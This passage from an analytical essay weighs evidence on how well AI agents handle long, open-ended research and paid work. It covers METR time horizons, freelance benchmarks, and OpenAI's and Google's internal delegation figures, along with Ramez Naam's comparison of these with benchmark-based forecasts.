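Agents show related weaknesses when they do the research themselves. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before. On a separate open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. If the task had come with a score, the model would not have had to choose a measure of success.

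Of the three substitutes, only expert judgment can assess the choice of goal. But it is slow, and reviewers' standards can drift as they get used to better work. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

### Whether slow or unclear feedback explains the weakness

Many researchers think agents are weak at open-ended projects because of how companies train them. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high rewards. This is easiest when a program can check the result within minutes, as in coding and mathematics, and much harder when the reward depends on whether a new research direction succeeded. If this explanation is right, agents should do well on tasks with quick, clear feedback and poorly on others.

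METR reported in June 2026 that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgment. Epoch AI similarly warns that the recent acceleration in programming and mathematics may not extend to work that is harder to check.

But easily checked tasks also usually have precise instructions, and AI companies train on many similar tasks. METR suggested that agents might do better on MirrorCode, the test of rebuilding existing programs, than on METR's own tasks because of the exact specification, the companies' training, or both. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* examined whether various properties of tasks, including how easy the result is to check, predict where agents do best, and found little or no support for any of them. The essay attributes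 this mainly to limits in its data and method, so the finding counts only slightly against the feedback explanation.

*Continual Learning Exam* better tests whether agents fail because feedback during the work is unclear, since its developers changed the feedback and kept the assignments the same. In one condition, an agent that failed a level was told what was wrong and could try again. This raised the share of levels passed by a median of only 5.3 percentage points, and some of that gain might have come from the second attempt alone. Unclear feedback during the work therefore can't be the main reason these agents failed, although they might have learned more from clear feedback during training.

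Some weaknesses of agents are unrelated to judgment or feedback. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software work, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. Feedback in this kind of work is fast, since clicking the wrong button has an immediate and obvious result. So slow feedback is at best one of several reasons why agents do well in some fields and badly in others.

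### Open mathematical problems

Open mathematical problems are a useful test case for the feedback argument because they offer clear feedback on the final result but very little along the way. If a proof is written in the language Lean, a computer can check whether every step is correct. *EdgeBench* includes 13 tasks that require large Lean proofs. Agents get guidance at intermediate stages and can extend a partial proof piece by piece. Nobody can give such guidance on an open problem, because the steps to a solution are unknown.

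An open problem has no human completion time, since no person has solved it. The years since somebody posed it don't measure the labour spent on it either, because many people may have worked on it for part of their careers, most of them on approaches that failed.

The path to a proof can be as unclear as the path of any open-ended research project. A mathematician may spend a year on an approach and discover at the last step that it can't work. Often nobody knows whether to look for a proof or a counterexample. The proof checker Lean can immediately confirm that an intermediate result is correct, but not that it will help solve the problem. An AI that settles an open problem without being told the approach has therefore handled slow feedback along the way.

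Open problems in mathematics are long projects with no known route to a solution, but their goal is fixed. Mathematicians agree on what a conjecture says and what would settle it, and a proof is usually much easier to check than to find. Success on these problems therefore doesn't show whether AI does well when nobody can check the final result or when people disagree about what the result should be.

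*Continual Learning Exam* includes a scale of learning ability. At the fourth level, an agent designs its own investigation of a research problem supplied by someone else. At the fifth, it also chooses which problems are worth pursuing and changes its plans as it learns more. Solving a famous conjecture is closer to the fourth level, because earlier mathematicians have already found a question that matters.

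Solving one famous problem also doesn't establish a model's success rate, which depends on how many other problems it tried and failed to solve. Researchers could measure that rate by choosing a set of open problems in advance and reporting every attempt. Testing how well a model chooses problems would be harder. Agents and mathematicians could both propose new conjectures, and experts could rank the conjectures without knowing who wrote each one. But it would be more convincing to check whether other mathematicians were still working on the conjectures ten years later.

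## Evidence from paid work and from inside AI companies

Clients usually decide within days whether to accept paid work, while a new conjecture takes much longer to judge. Paid work can also reveal a bias in constructed tests. Testers pick tasks they can specify and grade, while clients and employers need work done whether or not it could be made into a test.

### Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

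*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that freelancers had already done for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The projects took people an average of 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and cost an average of about $630 (median $200). More than half therefore count as multi-day projects, which is unusual for a test of agents.

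An agent gets the same brief and files that the freelancer got. Human graders then judge its work as a whole, comparing it with the freelancer's and deciding whether a reasonable client would accept it. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work for six of the 240 projects, or 2.5% (95% interval roughly 1% to 5%).

METR's time horizons imply a higher success rate than the best agent achieved. GPT-5, one of the strongest models of the time, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and its 80% horizon was about 0.29 times that, according to Zhao's fitted curves. A logistic curve through those two points predicts 14% success on an 11.5-hour task and more on shorter ones. Half of the projects take no longer than 11.5 hours, so the curve predicts at least 7% success across the whole set, nearly three times the best agent's rate.

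The projects' subject matter may explain this better than their length does. METR's tasks are mostly software, while many of the freelance projects end in a drawing, a video or a 3D model. Agents that perceive a screen poorly will struggle with such work even when it takes only an hour. The overall pass rate isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations, but either one is a reason not to apply METR's curve to freelance work in general.

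The index leaves out projects that require discussion with the client, which makes it easier than real freelancing. It is also stricter than it looks, because a second freelancer given the same brief would not always match the first one's work. Similarly, the maintainers in METR's review approved only 68% of the human-written patches. Agents have improved much since October 2025, so the 2.5% figure is a baseline for measuring progress, not an estimate of what agents can do in December 2026.

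### Research that OpenAI staff delegate to agents

OpenAI has published two accounts of how its own researchers use agents. The first, *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026), announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses this term for a system that can do clearly specified research work under a person's direction, including work that would take an experienced researcher a few days.

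OpenAI measured how often agents succeed by having an AI classifier judge the outcomes of tasks that researchers had delegated to them. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. The September analysis excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band involved at least one human intervention.

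The second account is OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18, 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the account's main figures, which count only tasks that agents finished without human intervention. The last two columns below are rough estimates from those figures, made by placing each band at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing a logistic curve of the kind METR uses through the two points.

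| Month in 2026 | Success, 2–4 hours | Success, 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, a doubling time of about five months. The 80% horizon barely changed, and it is much less certain because it lies far below the two bands. The implied 80% horizon would be 28 minutes if the October figure for the longer band were 32% instead of 35%, and seven minutes if that figure were 38%.

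September's claim about tasks lasting a few days can be consistent with these numbers because the two measure different things. Extending the October curve to a 24-hour task gives about a 17% chance of success without help. An agent that sometimes finishes such a task alone, and more often when a researcher corrects it along the way, fits OpenAI's description of an intern. It wouldn't fit a claim that researchers can hand over three-day tasks and expect to get them back finished.

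Success also varied widely with the type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running and serving models. The description above a TechRadar article by Udinmwen (2026) incorrectly states that agents "fail 75%" of these coding tasks. The 75% also includes tasks that agents completed after some human help.

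OpenAI's researchers find the agents valuable even at these success rates. In answer to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount to keep them. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. This figure measures running time, so it doesn't mean that agents did three times as much work as people. An agent that fails half the time can still be worth using if it takes one minute to start and a failure takes five minutes to spot.

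One weakness of the measurements is that they exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 40 of 100 tasks have no clear outcome and agents succeed on 46% of the other 60, the true success rate could be anywhere from 28% to 68%. Research probably produces many such tasks, since an experiment that shows no effect may be a success or a sign of a bug.

The estimated times also contain errors. METR found that 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, but OpenAI's bands are only a factor of two wide. Unless OpenAI's estimates are far more accurate, many tasks are in the wrong band. This makes success appear to depend less on length than it does, which flattens the fitted curve and can make the 80% horizon look too short.

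### Google's figures

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reaches a more reserved conclusion than OpenAI. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and says people remain involved even where agents have automated some of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute.

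That percentage isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 46% or 35%, because a code change may take ten minutes or a week, and a researcher who rewrites one line of an agent's work has contributed to it. The closest comparison is between 80% horizons. Naam's calculations, described below, imply horizons of about nine minutes for Google and 12 minutes for OpenAI.

Schoon (2026), in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*, describes a report that Gemini 4 did worse in real use than its impressive benchmark scores suggested, which Google disputed. Such complaints in a model's first days are weak evidence, because disappointed users have more reason to speak up.

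### Naam's comparison with benchmark projections

On November 21 the writer Ramez Naam used the two companies' data to argue that popular forecasts greatly overstate the length of task that AI can handle in real research. Naam compares horizons at 80% success, which is closer than 50% to what an employer would want before leaving an agent alone. Each ratio has the same form:

ratio = 80% horizon projected from benchmarks or a forecast ÷ 80% horizon inside the company.

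The main projection estimates METR time horizons for newer models that have only a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It bases these estimates on the relationship between index scores and time horizons in past models, which have both. Naam makes one comparison using the index scores of the companies' own models, another using the best model available on September 1, and a third using the original *AI 2027* scenario, an influential forecast of very rapid AI progress.

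| What Naam divides by the internal horizon | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Projection for the company's own model | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Projection for the best model on September 1 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

The bottom row also gives the internal horizons. Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 gives 12 minutes for OpenAI, and dividing it by 177 gives nine minutes for Google. If the same horizons apply to the top row, the projections were about 6.6 hours for OpenAI's own models and 6.2 hours for Google's. OpenAI's 12 minutes is close to the 16 minutes implied by the two bands in EconoTimes, so Naam's reading of the company's data seems reasonable.

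Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. The March and October figures support this at 80% success, but much less so at 50%, where the doubling time of five months is not very far from the 3.6 months in recent accounts of METR's data. Agents at OpenAI seem to be getting much better at tasks they used to fail while remaining unreliable on short ones.

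### Objections to the comparison

**The projected horizons are estimates, not measurements.** The 26.7-hour figure comes from an index of other tests, most of them short, rather than from METR timing the companies' models on 27-hour tasks. The projection relies on the old relationship between the index and the time horizon still holding.

A rough check suggests that the ratio of 33 in the table's top row holds up fairly well against this objection, but the ratio of 133 in the bottom row does not. On METR's current tasks, the 80% horizon is a quarter or less of the 50% horizon for nearly every model, so an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would mean a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours. Faisal's account puts the 50% horizon of recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 hours, which would make their 80% horizon ten hours at most. The 6.6 hours projected for OpenAI's own model is consistent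 with that.

Direct measurements are imprecise as well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, a twelvefold range. An error of that size could shrink Naam's gap considerably, but it could equally widen it.

**Some delegated tasks may be impossible.** Test makers try to remove tasks that nobody can finish, but researchers often can't know in advance whether an idea will work. If one in five delegated tasks is impossible, a perfect agent would score 80% however short the tasks were. Any real agent would score below 80% at every length, so its 80% horizon would be zero.

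Impossible tasks could have lowered the October figures. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent that succeeds on 46% of all tasks succeeds on 51% of the possible ones. The same correction to the longer band raises the implied 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 26, or to 44 if one task in five is impossible. Either correction closes only a small part of a 33-fold gap.

People also fail at tasks that are possible, and neither company gives a human baseline. Ord fitted a curve to the human attempts in METR's data, and it implies an 80% horizon of about four minutes. Those attempts came from people of differing ability, so a typical programmer may still be reliable on longer tasks. But the result shows that an 80% horizon of 12 minutes is not obviously poor by human standards.

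**The hours may refer to different people.** METR's times are for newcomers, while OpenAI's estimates are for "a human", which could also mean a researcher who works with the code every day. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, so if OpenAI's 12 minutes are for such a researcher, a newcomer would take 1 to 3.6 hours. This could explain more of the gap than any of the other objections.

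Researchers probably give agents tasks that they expect agents to do well, which would raise the success rate and make Naam's ratios too small. But they may also lower the success rate by doing easy ten-minute jobs themselves and delegating ones that a colleague has already failed to do. Starting an agent also takes so little effort that people may try it on tasks with a poor chance of success. Without a record of the tasks that researchers kept for themselves, we cannot tell which effect is larger.

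The best model on September 1 may have come from Anthropic, which is in neither column of the table. If so, comparing that model's projected horizon with the internal results of OpenAI and Google would mix the effect of real work with the difference between models. The ratios of 33 and 41 avoid this problem by using each company's own model, and they are about a quarter of the ratios in the bottom row.

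Anthropic has published much less evidence that could settle the question. According to Newsroom America, a METR study from early November found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, but the study was heavily redacted. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence. Even if the pace had doubled, the company's internal time horizon could not be inferred from that, since many short tasks could speed up research as much as a few long ones.

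### How much of the gap remains

Some of these corrections can be roughly combined and applied to the 33-fold gap at OpenAI. If OpenAI's estimates are for insiders who are five times as fast as newcomers, and one task in ten is impossible, the gap shrinks to about fourfold. If insiders are 18 times as fast and one task in five is impossible, it disappears. If the estimates are already for newcomers and nearly every task is possible, almost all of the gap remains.

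A severalfold gap seems more likely than either extreme. Agents do worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, and worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. Delegated research is often messy, and researchers care about the whole result. These findings come from separate tests and don't rely on the companies' data. They support the direction of Naam's argument, but not a figure as precise as 33.

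Naam's conclusion about forecasts is better supported than the ratios themselves. Someone who takes a projected 80% horizon of 26.7 hours to mean that an agent can be left alone with three days of research would be badly disappointed, even if most of the gap came from how people define the hours. But the 12-minute figure could lead readers to underestimate the agents. It is the task length at which OpenAI's researchers can expect an agent left alone to succeed four times in five, and the same agents finished over a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help.

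### Why company data can't replace a task battery

Asking companies for more of their own data instead of building tests would cost outsiders almost nothing and would cover work that somebody wanted done. But a test battery has the advantage that its tasks stay the same when a new agent attempts them, whereas researchers change what they delegate as soon as agents improve.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research work and found that the mix changed a lot between January and August. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. Technical help and monitoring of runs then grew noticeably. Monitoring had the 79% success rate, so part of the increase from 23% to 46% may have come from delegating more monitoring.

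A change in the mix of delegated tasks can raise the overall success rate even if the agents haven't improved. In an invented example, agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on coding tasks. If monitoring grows from 10% to 30% of all delegated tasks, overall success rises from 30% to 41%. OpenAI's researchers have also been delegating more high-level and longer tasks. If these are harder than older tasks in the same time band, the published rates understate how much the agents have improved. OpenAI warned that changes in delegation could affect its November comparison.

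A company could correct for some of this by reporting the success rate for each type of task and averaging those rates with fixed weights. In the example, fixed weights would correctly give the same result in both periods. This works only if tasks within each type stay equally hard, and the "research code" tasks in January may have been much simpler than those in October.

Rerunning old tasks would be better. When a researcher delegates a task, the company could save the instructions, code and data, then give the same task to later agents. This would turn a sample of real work into a private set of tests. Tasks in which the researcher stepped in halfway would still be hard to rerun, because a different agent might need help at another point or ask a question that the researcher never answered.

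Outsiders cannot do any of this themselves. They have no access to the code, can't check the classifier's judgments, and see only the results the company chooses to publish. OpenAI changed its method between September and November, which may well have improved it, but readers can't apply the new method to the old tasks to see what difference it made. A company that wants to look advanced, or to reassure regulators that its agents are under control, also has an interest in the results.

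Delegated tasks are only part of a researcher's job. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, commenting on an Anthropic chart of how far its work is automated, argues that delegating a task is different from automating it, and that automating tasks is different from automating the process they belong to. He expects agents to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, while people keep the work between those tasks, which is hard to describe but essential. He sees a precedent in software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They release software somewhat faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much their users have gained.

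If Narayanan is right, agents could succeed at every task researchers delegate while people still decide what to work on and what to do with the results. OpenAI's data fits this so far, since high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. But planning takes few words, so the amount of text is a poor measure of who makes the decisions. A better test would follow research projects from the first idea to the final result and record which choices people made.
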